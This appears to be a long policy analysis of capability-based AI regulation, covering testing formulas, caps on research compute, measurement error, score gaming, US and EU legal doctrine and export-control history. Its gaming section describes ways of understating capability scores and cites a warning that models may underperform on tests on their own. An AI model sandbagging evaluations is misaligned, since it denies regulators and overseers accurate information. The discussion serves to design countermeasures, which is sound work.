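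This happens because the entry line is based on compute while the slope is based on capability. A drafter can fix this by covering any model that either exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP or scores at least 140. The requirement for the efficient model is then 110 days whether or not it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the jump at a score of 140 is only 10 days.

This fix would bring more models under the law. Epoch AI's early table already listed 35 models at 140 or above by the end of 2025, and developers near that score would need to know whether their models reached it. The agency could reduce the burden by scoring public models itself and notifying the developers. It could also raise the entry score over time, as long as the slope started from the new score.

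The cliff also grows with each duty that starts at the same threshold. Ten days of testing may be cheap, but a first audit, an insurance policy and a security programme could together cost far more. A low entry threshold works best if crossing it triggers only registration and a little testing, and the heavier duties start from zero higher on the scale.

With those two precautions, the combination keeps most of the advantages of both forms. If compute alone decides who is covered, the combination keeps the certainty of a threshold but loses much of the smoothness of a continuous measure.

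### A cap on the share of computing used for research

A regulator can also adjust a rule by changing one number that applies to every company. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of an AI company's computing power that it may use to make its models more capable. Their main scenario starts in January 2027 with a cap of 15 percent.

The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, what type of chip it used and for how long. It would convert usage of different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Any job that helps improve capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also improved safety. The company would then publish each purpose's share of total usage, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

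In an example from the plan, a company spends 64 percent of its computing on capabilities research, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on other research, and the rest runs misuse monitors or sits idle. The company then shifts somewhat less computing than the 15 percent cap would require, which leaves 19 percent for capabilities research, 51 percent for customers and 11 percent for other research. It keeps all its chips and can earn more from them, which should make the cap easier to accept than an order to switch them off.

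Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15 percent cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up more durable rules. They published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

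The weak point is deciding which research counts. In a fuller version of the plan on its own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this is hard to define precisely and that the basic checks would not stop a company determined to cheat. They suggest publishing figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as unrelated to capabilities. The disclosures would start as part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later move to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

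Other limits on research would need much the same records. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade nearly any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Verified disclosure is useful even if legislators never agree on a cap, and it seems to be the part of the plan most ready for a statute.

Like the limit in SB 27, a cap on research's share of a company's computing lets research grow as the total grows. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research computing by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total then grew 2.5 times a year, roughly as fast as the world's annual additions of AI computing capacity have grown since 2024, research computing would return to its old level after about 19 months, though it would still be far below what it would have been without the cap. A drafter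 who wanted to hold research computing steady would have to lower the percentage as the total rose, or cap the amount directly.

Where the freed computing goes also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. The 75 percent is an assumption, and the model can't show how well safety research works in reality. Still, the result suggests that a minimum share of computing for safety research may be as useful as a maximum share for capabilities research.

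The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, includes such a minimum. It would reserve, for example, 70 percent of computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Any capabilities work they passed off as safety research would then also help their competitors, so auditors would not have to separate the two as precisely.

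The main alternative to a cap is a delay. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a rule that would let companies use models for AI research only once they are a certain number of months old. The number of months can be adjusted, like the cap's percentage. They judge caps about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has longer-term benefits. They belong to the group behind the cap, so their assessment is not independent.

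Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sceptical about the whole field, arguing that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI would mean in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and encouraging companies to move resources elsewhere only once they cross one. This avoids slowing down too early, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

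The AI Futures Project acknowledges another drawback, which is that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and AI can help with safety research, so the group would adjust the shares using a measure such as the Epoch index.

A statute could do this with a formula. For example, a hypothetical statute could let a company whose best model scores S use up to 26 − (S − 174) percent of its computing for capabilities research, with the limit never falling below 5 percent or rising above 26. The limit would be 26 percent at a score of 174 and 15 percent at 185. The leading company would reach 185 in about nine months if scores kept rising by 14 points a year. The score would have to come from the company's best model, released or not, because otherwise a company could keep its limit high by not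 releasing its strongest model.

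## Handling measurement error and gaming

The formulas for testing days and for research computing both multiply a capability score, so any error in the score becomes an error in the duty. Some errors arise by chance, and others arise because a developer whose duties grow with its model's score has an incentive to lower that score.

### What a wrong score costs

Suppose a capability index has a standard error of 2 points, so about two thirds of measured scores fall within 2 points of the true score. One law imposes a duty costing €10 million on every model that scores 150 or more. Another charges €1 million for each additional point across a range that extends well below and above 150.

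With the threshold, a model whose true score is d points from the cutoff lands on the wrong side with probability Φ(−d ÷ 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Each such mistake misplaces the full €10 million, because the developer either wrongly pays it or wrongly avoids it. The expected misplaced burden is therefore €10 million × Φ(−d ÷ 2). With the slope, the expected misplaced burden is €1 million times the average size of the error in points, which for a bell curve is 2 × √(2 ÷ π), or about 1.6.

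| True score's distance from the line | Chance of landing on the wrong side | Misplaced burden, threshold | Misplaced burden, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | €5.0 million | €1.6 million |
| 2 points | 16% | €1.6 million | €1.6 million |
| 4 points | 2.3% | €0.23 million | €1.6 million |

The slope makes charges more accurate for models within about one standard error of the threshold and less accurate for all others. An agency would almost never misclassify a model 10 points from the threshold, but under the slope its developer would still pay €1.6 million too much or too little on average.

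A slope that also stops at €10 million doesn't reduce the total error either, if models lie evenly along the scale. If there is one model at each point and every score comes out one point too high, the threshold adds a cost of €10 million for one extra model, while the slope, which now covers ten points, adds €1 million for each of ten models. Tiers that add up to €10 million would give the same total.

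With the threshold, every mistake is worth €10 million, while with the slope only about one mistake in twenty exceeds €4 million. This is a good reason to prefer the slope for a safety law, because a model that gets 50 days of testing instead of 60 is probably almost as safe, while a model that gets no testing may not be.

### Eighty days for Gemini 3 Pro, give or take

Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The testing clause requires 10 + 5 × (S − 140) days of testing, where S is the score. That comes to 80 days for the central score, 68 for the lower end of the interval and 102 for the upper end. A developer who tests for 80 days might therefore be doing 12 days too many or 22 too few.

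Some intervals are much wider. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.27, which would mean 36 days of testing, but its interval runs from 139.50 to 152.48, so the required testing could range from the 10-day minimum to 72 days. GPT-5 has no interval because the index defines its score as 150. Any error in measuring GPT-5 shows up in other models' scores instead.

With a threshold of 150, the agency could not have said with much confidence which side seven of the models in the table were on, because their intervals included 150. Five models scored above 150, but only Gemini 3 Pro's interval lay entirely above it.

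### Errors that the interval leaves out

An interval covers only the kinds of error that the statistician put into the calculation. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

where validity depends on how well the test's questions separate the best models. Questions lose this power as models outgrow them or as developers train on them. Better questions reduce the noise, but they don't remove a bias such as a consistent failure to get a model's best work out of it. If that failure lowers every score by 3 points, the €1 million slope undercharges every developer by €3 million, however narrow the intervals look.

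Reported intervals can leave out large measurement errors, as METR's time horizons show. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 hours or 28. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

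The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A limit on how fast capability grows, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, might therefore rely on more stable estimates than a fee based on the capability level. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

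The choice of curve also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a fee per doubling would be the same for both.

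### What developers gain from a low score

Companies normally want high scores because they attract customers and investors. If legal duties increase with the score, companies also have a reason to want a low score on the test that determines those duties.

Under the €1 million slope, any developer that hides 3 points saves €3 million. Under the threshold, hiding 3 points saves €10 million for a developer between 150 and 153 and nothing for one at 160. A slope therefore gives every developer a reason to understate its score, while a threshold concentrates that incentive among developers just above it. Gamed scores should cluster just below a threshold, as French firms did at 49 employees, so an agency knows to look hardest there, but under a slope they could be anywhere.

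The incentive to understate a model's score depends on how much testing costs. At a hypothetical $20,000 per testing day, each point hidden under the testing clause would save a developer $100,000, which may not justify the risk of a scandal. The cap weakens the incentive further for the leading models. The developer of Claude Fable 5.2 would have to understate its score by more than 12 points before the required testing fell below 120 days.

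A developer can lower a score without falsifying anything. The simplest way is to put little effort into *elicitation*, which means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by giving it suitable tools and a long time to think. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among the ways companies could understate dangerous capabilities. They could also give outside testers a weaker version, skip relevant tests, or leave out key results. Or they could hand over a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, which would reveal little about what the model can do once someone gets around the refusals.

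The index can produce a score from any subset of the tests, so the choice of tests matters. A developer whose model is better at mathematics than at software engineering would rather submit only the software results, to get a lower score. Developers could also exploit timing, as banks do when they shrink their indicators at the end of the year. A developer could submit a model just before the last stage of training, then finish training it after the agency has issued a score.

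Splitting a product is harder to recognise as gaming. A company might sell one model for biology and another for programming, each with a score of 148, instead of one model with a score of 153. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tests usually examine one model at a time and can miss what someone could do by combining two models with different strengths. A company can also split a product over time by releasing a series of updates that are each too small to require a new test.

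Developers can make some capability measures look worse more easily than others. Kaplan thinks this is very easy to do with pretraining loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that models may also underperform on tests of their own accord.

### Independent testers and required effort

The EU already asks for outside testers in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The reference page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a company may skip outside testing if no qualified evaluator is available, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Since similarity depends partly on benchmark results, a model whose scores understate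 its capabilities could avoid the testing that might have revealed the error. A statute should not exempt a model from outside testing because of a low score.

Independent testers still depend on the developer for access. When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic, the company could redact confidential material, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings relied significantly on the redacted material. Any testing law should include the same right, so that readers can discount conclusions whose evidence they can't see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Because the offer is voluntary, the company could withdraw it, and testers who hope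 to be invited back may be reluctant to annoy the company. An agency could reduce both problems by assigning the testers itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

The agency also needs to know that the public gets the same model that the testers examined. Recording a digital fingerprint of the model's files would help, but any legitimate change to the files would alter the fingerprint, and the fingerprint would not show whether the company had later added tools.

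According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code also requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, matched both to what potential misusers could do and to how people are expected to use the model. These methods include giving the model more computing time, better tools and extra training. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises testers to consider how much effort a realistic adversary would make, and to keep versions of a model that refuse fewer requests.

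A requirement for "state-of-the-art" effort is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so a developer and an agency can disagree about whether a test met it. A fixed protocol, with the same thinking time and tools for every model, would be easier to enforce and would make scores more comparable, but it could miss the abilities of a model that works best with unusual tools. The agency could run the fixed protocol on every model, then give testers a set number of hours to try to beat the result, and count the higher score.

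Publishing the protocol helps, but developers can train on any questions that are published. Esposito and Zhang recommend transparent procedures with a protected and regularly renewed pool of questions. They expect the cost to keep rising because few experts can write questions that still challenge the best models. Some developers write down their tests and scoring rules before they begin, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that testers often discover design flaws only while running a test, so the law would have to allow documented corrections.

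### Which number counts

Using the highest of several measures makes gaming harder, because a developer has to lower all of them at once. Kaplan proposes four measures for pacing AI, but they are in different units. A statute could use a separate formula to convert each measure into testing days, then apply the largest result.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three scores of the same capability have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points, the highest overstates the truth by about 1.7 points on average, or 8 days of testing. The law should fix the number of measures in advance and subtract the expected excess. Otherwise, developers will be worse off each time the agency adds a test. The law could also treat any score a company advertises as a minimum, since companies want to look good, though they might respond by advertising fewer scores.

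Another option is to use one end of the interval. The lower end protects developers from duties based on ability that their models may not have, but it gives them a reason to keep the interval wide. Qwen3-Max's duty, for example, would be only 10 days. The upper end reverses this incentive, because more testing narrows the interval and usually reduces the duty. Qwen3-Max's duty would then be 72 days, about the same as the 73 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose central score is nearly 5 points higher. That seems harsh if the interval is wide only because the agency ran few tests, so a developer should be able to pay for more tests.

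A buffer zone suits the separate thresholds for specific dangers. Suppose that missing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as imposing needless controls on a harmless one. The controls are then worth imposing whenever the chance that the model is over the line exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. With a standard error of 2 points and no other information about the model, the buffer should extend 2.6 points below the line. However, a model truly 2 points below the line would then face the controls about 61 percent of the time. Developers would also start treating the lower edge of the buffer as the threshold.

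When duties rise steadily with measured capability, a buffer for measurement error adds the same amount to everyone's duty. A drafter can do this more openly by changing the formula's starting point.

### Retests, penalties and appeals

A score can become outdated without any deceit, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for these improvements in the result or giving the result an expiry date. A law should also require a new test after a major update. It should define a major update by the change from the last version that the agency tested, not from the last one released. Otherwise, a company could add 10 points through a series of small updates without triggering a new test.

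The score increase that triggers a retest should not be too small. If the trigger is a rise of 2 points and each score has an independent standard error of 2, an unchanged model would seem to qualify about a quarter of the time. Developers could exploit the same noise by asking for repeated tests and keeping the lowest result. The agency should instead average repeated scores for an unchanged model. Averaging three scores cuts the typical error from 1.6 points to 0.9, though it doesn't reduce bias.

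If a product is split into several models, the agency could score them as a family, using the best result any member gets on each test. This might exaggerate the danger when a company has many small, specialised models. Where the law measures compute, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends assuming that a developer can reduce the compute needed for a new model by up to a factor of ten by building it from an old one. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then count as 2 × 10²⁶. The tenfold figure is an upper estimate from early 2025, so applying it to every such model would set the count too high for many of them.

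Penalties for misreporting have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a false score saves a company €3 million and the agency detects one in five false scores, the fine must exceed €15 million to make misreporting unprofitable on average. A maximum like the $1 million in California's SB 53 would be far too low.

A penalty for lying doesn't apply to a developer that made a poor effort at testing. Larsen and Dean worry about a similar problem with reports on computing use, where a company can gradually shift towards activities that improve the reported figure without anyone intending to deceive. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they have not used the most worrying forms of evasion. A testing law could require a signed statement that the company gave testers the strongest version of its model and all the tools it uses itself. Executives who sign may order their own checks,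 although employees could still hide something from them.

Developers also need a way to contest a score. A continuous measure creates more disputes than a threshold because every developer would gain from a score one point lower, but less is at stake in most of them. The statute could set a minimum for appeals, such as a difference of 10 days in required testing, and have the model retested by a second group of testers who haven't seen the first result. The developer would comply during the appeal and get a refund if it won, as banks do when they contest their deposit insurance premiums.

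### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can matter a great deal when a user count is disputed. In April 2023 the European Commission decided that Zalando, an online fashion shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, had passed the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only people exposed to the other sellers' information should count, and estimated their number at about 30 million from those sellers' share of sales. The Commission counted everyone who used the platform, more than 83 million people.

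The EU's General Court dismissed Zalando's appeal in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). According to Euronews (2025), the court reasoned that Zalando could not tell which users had been exposed to the other sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed. heise online's *Classification as VLOP* reports that Zalando intends to keep contesting the original decision, which is more than two years old.

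This reasoning suits AI testing because developers control most of the evidence. If a company can't show that testers had the strongest version of its model, or won't let them use its tools, the agency should assume the highest score consistent with the results. Otherwise, companies could reduce their legal obligations by keeping poor records.

The safety reason for a broad first filter also supports putting the burden on developers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to examine too many models rather than too few. Similarly, in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), which proposes a definition for limits on research computing, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI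 company does, and their definition then excludes certain kinds of work.

The burden should shift to the agency when the uncertainty comes from the agency's own test. A developer that has handed over everything shouldn't be disadvantaged indefinitely by a wide interval that more testing could narrow. The agency could start by using the upper end of the interval, offer further tests by a fixed date, and switch to the central score if it fails to run them.

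The agency can require extra testing as a precaution, even if a company has done nothing wrong. But before fining a company for manipulating a score, the agency should have to prove the manipulation, because a low score may be due only to the index's 2-point error.

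## Keeping the measure lawful and up to date

A developer that loses a dispute over its score can still challenge the law that gives the score legal effect. American courts would mainly ask whether the law is clear enough to obey and whether the legislature left too many decisions to others. European courts ask similar questions using different legal terms.

### Clear enough to obey

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what they must do, and to restrain the officials who enforce it. Courts can strike down a law that does neither as "void for vagueness". In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made state contractors pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Workers in one place earned many different rates, and the law didn't define which rate counted or how far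 the locality extended.

A duty for any "sufficiently capable" model has the same defect, because a developer cannot tell which tasks count or how well a model must do them. A duty for any model that scores 150 on a named version of a named index leaves much less to guess. Courts might still uphold the vaguer wording. They tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can take legal advice or ask the agency what a rule means. They also tolerate more when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. They are least likely to uphold the vaguer wording if the agency explains it only after punishing someone.

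Even if the formula is exact, a developer may not know its model's score until the agency has tested the model. That is uncertainty about a fact, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is not vague merely because a fact is hard to establish. Changing the index after a model's release is riskier. If a refit raises a released model's score from 150 to 153, the agency should not fine the developer because its testing was 15 days shorter than the new score requires. New versions of the index should apply only to later releases.

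In EU law, the principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise and their effects foreseeable, especially when they can cost people money. The AI Act's broad terms have raised some doubt about whether it meets this standard. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* asks whether GPT-3 or even GPT-2 counts as a "general-purpose" model, meaning one that displays "significant generality". The paper predicted that the 10²⁵ threshold would matter more in practice than a presumption should, because the threshold gave regulators an actual cutoff.

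### How small is a small electric motor?

The US Energy Policy and Conservation Act lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a federal court upheld the definition under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

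The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and follow an agency's reading only as far as they find it persuasive. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a court hearing the motor case today might choose whichever definition fit the statute better. The Act required the department to set standards and tests, but did not expressly direct it to define the term.

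"Frontier" is at least as vague as "small". Suppose Congress required testing for "frontier models" and an agency applied the testing formula to models scoring 140 or more. If the best model scored 174, the developer of a model scoring 141 could argue that a model 33 points behind is not at the frontier, and a judge might well agree. Congress could prevent the dispute by writing 140 into the statute, or by directing the agency to set and revise the score at which testing begins. *Loper Bright* does not rule out the second option, because Congress would have plainly given the agency that power.

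The agency would also have to defend its numbers, because a court can set aside a regulation as arbitrary if the agency cannot give a reasoned explanation for it. Judges usually accept that a threshold must be set somewhere, but a formula gives a challenger more to attack, since the starting score, the slope and the cap each need a reason. Records of how many hours testers needed for earlier models would help justify five days per point.

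### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may not hand its power to legislate to an agency. It may let an agency fill in a law if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and leave only details to agencies.

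The closest precedent for a sliding fee is a 2025 case about telephone companies, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The companies pay a percentage of certain revenues into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and the Federal Communications Commission recalculates the percentage every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress should have set a rate or a maximum. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because the statute gave the commission enough guidance on what the fund was for and how much to raise. A fee that rises with capability should be defensible for the same reason if the statute ties it to a purpose, such as paying for government evaluations.

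The *major questions doctrine* is a bigger threat to later changes. Under it, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly said so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical agency that starts with a compute threshold under a broad power to set "technical conditions". Ten years later, a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with little compute, and the agency adds a capability test. A sceptical court could hold that Congress had never clearly authorised a licensing regime on that basis. A statute should therefore state that the agency may replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold.

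These limits on delegation apply to Congress and federal agencies. In California, the Legislature must settle the fundamental policy and give adequate guidance for the rest. This rule matters for SB 27 because, as Mowshowitz notes, the government would decide how the bill's limits on AI development change over time. It also matters for a proposed ballot initiative that, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), would let a new commission define the capability threshold. Either would be legally safer if it listed the findings that justify a change.

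Congress could also override a state's formula. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would displace for three years state laws specifically regulating AI model development. California's numbers would be badly out of date by the end of that period unless the Legislature kept updating them while the law was unenforceable.

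### A score kept by a private body

Using an outside index raises a separate problem, because a private organisation could change what the law requires. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners agree on wages and hours binding on everyone else in the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission decided. The telephone fund also relies on a private company to project its costs, but the Federal Communications Commission remains in charge of the result.

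A statute that adopted the Epoch Capabilities Index "as revised from time to time" would be the easiest to challenge, because Epoch AI could change a developer's duties by adding a test. If the statute names one dated version, the legislature chooses the measure itself, much as California did with the April 2021 edition of SAE's driving levels. An agency can adopt later versions after checking them, and should be free to reject any of them.

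The same distinction matters for private auditors. SB 813, a recently signed California law, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set the baseline standards and require independent testing against them. Auditors who apply the state's standards resemble the company that administers the telephone fund, but if they also wrote the standards, they would be closer to the coal producers.

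The EU's leading case on delegating public powers, *Meroni* (1958), concerned private bodies that calculated a levy on steelmakers' scrap metal. The Court of Justice annulled the demands for payment because the bodies had exercised real discretion without proper supervision. Public authorities may delegate only clearly defined tasks that they can review. They could probably delegate running a fixed set of tests and reporting the score, but probably not choosing which dangers to test for.

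### What the Commission may change by itself

Under the EU treaties, only legislation adopted by Parliament and the Council can set the "essential elements" of a law. That legislation can let the Commission adjust other elements through *delegated acts*, within stated limits. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices reserved for the legislature, including choices about powers over people on board ships.

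The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ is clearly within this power. Replacing the Act's uniform duties with duties that rise with a score would probably need new legislation, because it would change what providers must do rather than which providers the duties cover.

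The Commission also cannot change some of the Act's wording. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out that the Act's rules on systemic risk cover "models", which made sense when legislators drafted them. Agents and other systems built around models may become a larger source of danger, but changing a numerical threshold would not extend these rules to them.

### Fourteen years of MTOPS

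US controls on computer exports show how a threshold's value, and later the measure itself, can become outdated. The government worried that foreign buyers would use powerful computers to develop weapons. It rated each machine in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence to export those above a set limit to certain countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace how the limit rose in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The figures from 1996 onward are for countries such as China and Russia.

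| Year | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The government raised the limit almost a thousandfold in ten years, based more on which computers were on the market than on the danger they posed. In August 2000 the White House expected computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the limit at 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the President's justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis after the limit rose to 190,000.

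Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Keeping the limit at its 1992 level would have required licences for ordinary office machines, but raising it removed the requirement for computers that could still do the same military work.

Raising the limits also did not fix the measure's flaws. MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory. Buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster of up to 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adds that the formula counted simple operations that ordinary chips performed for multimedia, and that including them could double a machine's apparent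 power for scientific work.

In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, but the government did not replace it until April 2006. One reason was that Congress had written the measure into a 1998 statute. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the controls but kept them because the statute required it. The House rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Some alternatives to MTOPS were hard to define, and others needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

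The replacement counts how many trillion calculations on 64-bit numbers a computer performs per second. It multiplies that rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for most others. A computer that performs 2 trillion such calculations per second scores 1.8 if it has vector processors and 0.6 if it has most other kinds. The new limit was 0.75, so only the computer with vector processors needed a licence.

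That limit soon needed raising too. The countries that coordinate these controls agreed on a higher one in December 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The President had to report to Congress before applying it, and Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* dates that report to February 2011, 14 months later.

The 2006 rule also corrected a 500-MTOPS figure elsewhere in the regulations that officials had repeatedly overlooked when they raised the main limit. An AI law should state each number in one schedule and refer to that schedule everywhere else.

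### Four ways to update, and how long they take

An AI law can leave updates to the legislature, agency rulemaking, a scheduled review or delegated acts. The delays below are rough estimates that include preparation time. The last column converts them into points on the Epoch index at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

| Method | Likely delay | Rise in the best score meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the legislature | 1 to 3 years | 14 to 42 points |
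| US agency rulemaking | 6 months to 3 years | 7 to 42 points |
| California's annual review | 1 to 2 years | 14 to 28 points |
| Delegated act under the AI Act | 9 to 18 months | 10 to 21 points |

Most of these methods could take longer than the 19 months that the best models need to cross the testing formula's whole slope.

SB 53 took about a year to go from introduction to entry into force, and the AI Act took more than three years. A legislature can act faster in an emergency, but it may also go a decade without acting.

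A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take and answer comments, and then wait 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip sales to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for a particular kind of update.

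California considered letting an agency update the scope of its AI legislation but decided against it. SB 1047 would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, and early versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust that bill's scope. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments replaced that power with an annual report. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the main definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. Only the Legislature can adopt them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

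A recommendation made on January 1, 2027 could become law that autumn and would normally take effect in January 2028. If a new training method appeared in February 2027, the department might not address it until the next report, and the resulting change might not take effect until January 2029. Legislators can act without waiting for a report, so the review may be useful mainly because it makes inaction harder to excuse. AB 1, the bill to strengthen SB 53, came before the first report was due.

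Delegated acts are quicker because they do not require a new law. The Commission consults experts from the member states and usually publishes a draft for comment. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

For AI, the best arrangement is probably to give an agency explicit power to make temporary changes immediately. Each change could expire after a year unless the agency confirmed it through the ordinary process. Companies would get less warning, so the statute should limit the size of each temporary change, for example by letting it add at most 20 days of testing.

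### Rules that adjust themselves

A rule can also avoid these delays by referring to a quantity that changes over time, such as the best existing model's score. Suppose a developer had to obtain 120 days of testing for a model as good as the world's best, and five days fewer for each point by which it fell short. If B is the best existing score and S is the model's own, the required number of days is 120 − 5 × (B − S), or 10 if that is greater. The table compares this *relative* measure with the earlier *absolute* formula, 10 + 5 × (S − 140), without its cap.

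| New model's score | Best existing score | Absolute measure | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 60 days | 120 days |
| 150 | 174 | 60 days | 10 days |
| 174 | 174 | 180 days | 120 days |
| 188 | 188 | 250 days | 120 days |

The relative measure never becomes outdated, because the leading model always gets 120 days. But once another model has reached 174, a new model at 150 needs only 10 days, even though it can do as much harm as earlier models at 150 could. The requirement for the leading model also stays at 120 days, however dangerous leading models become.

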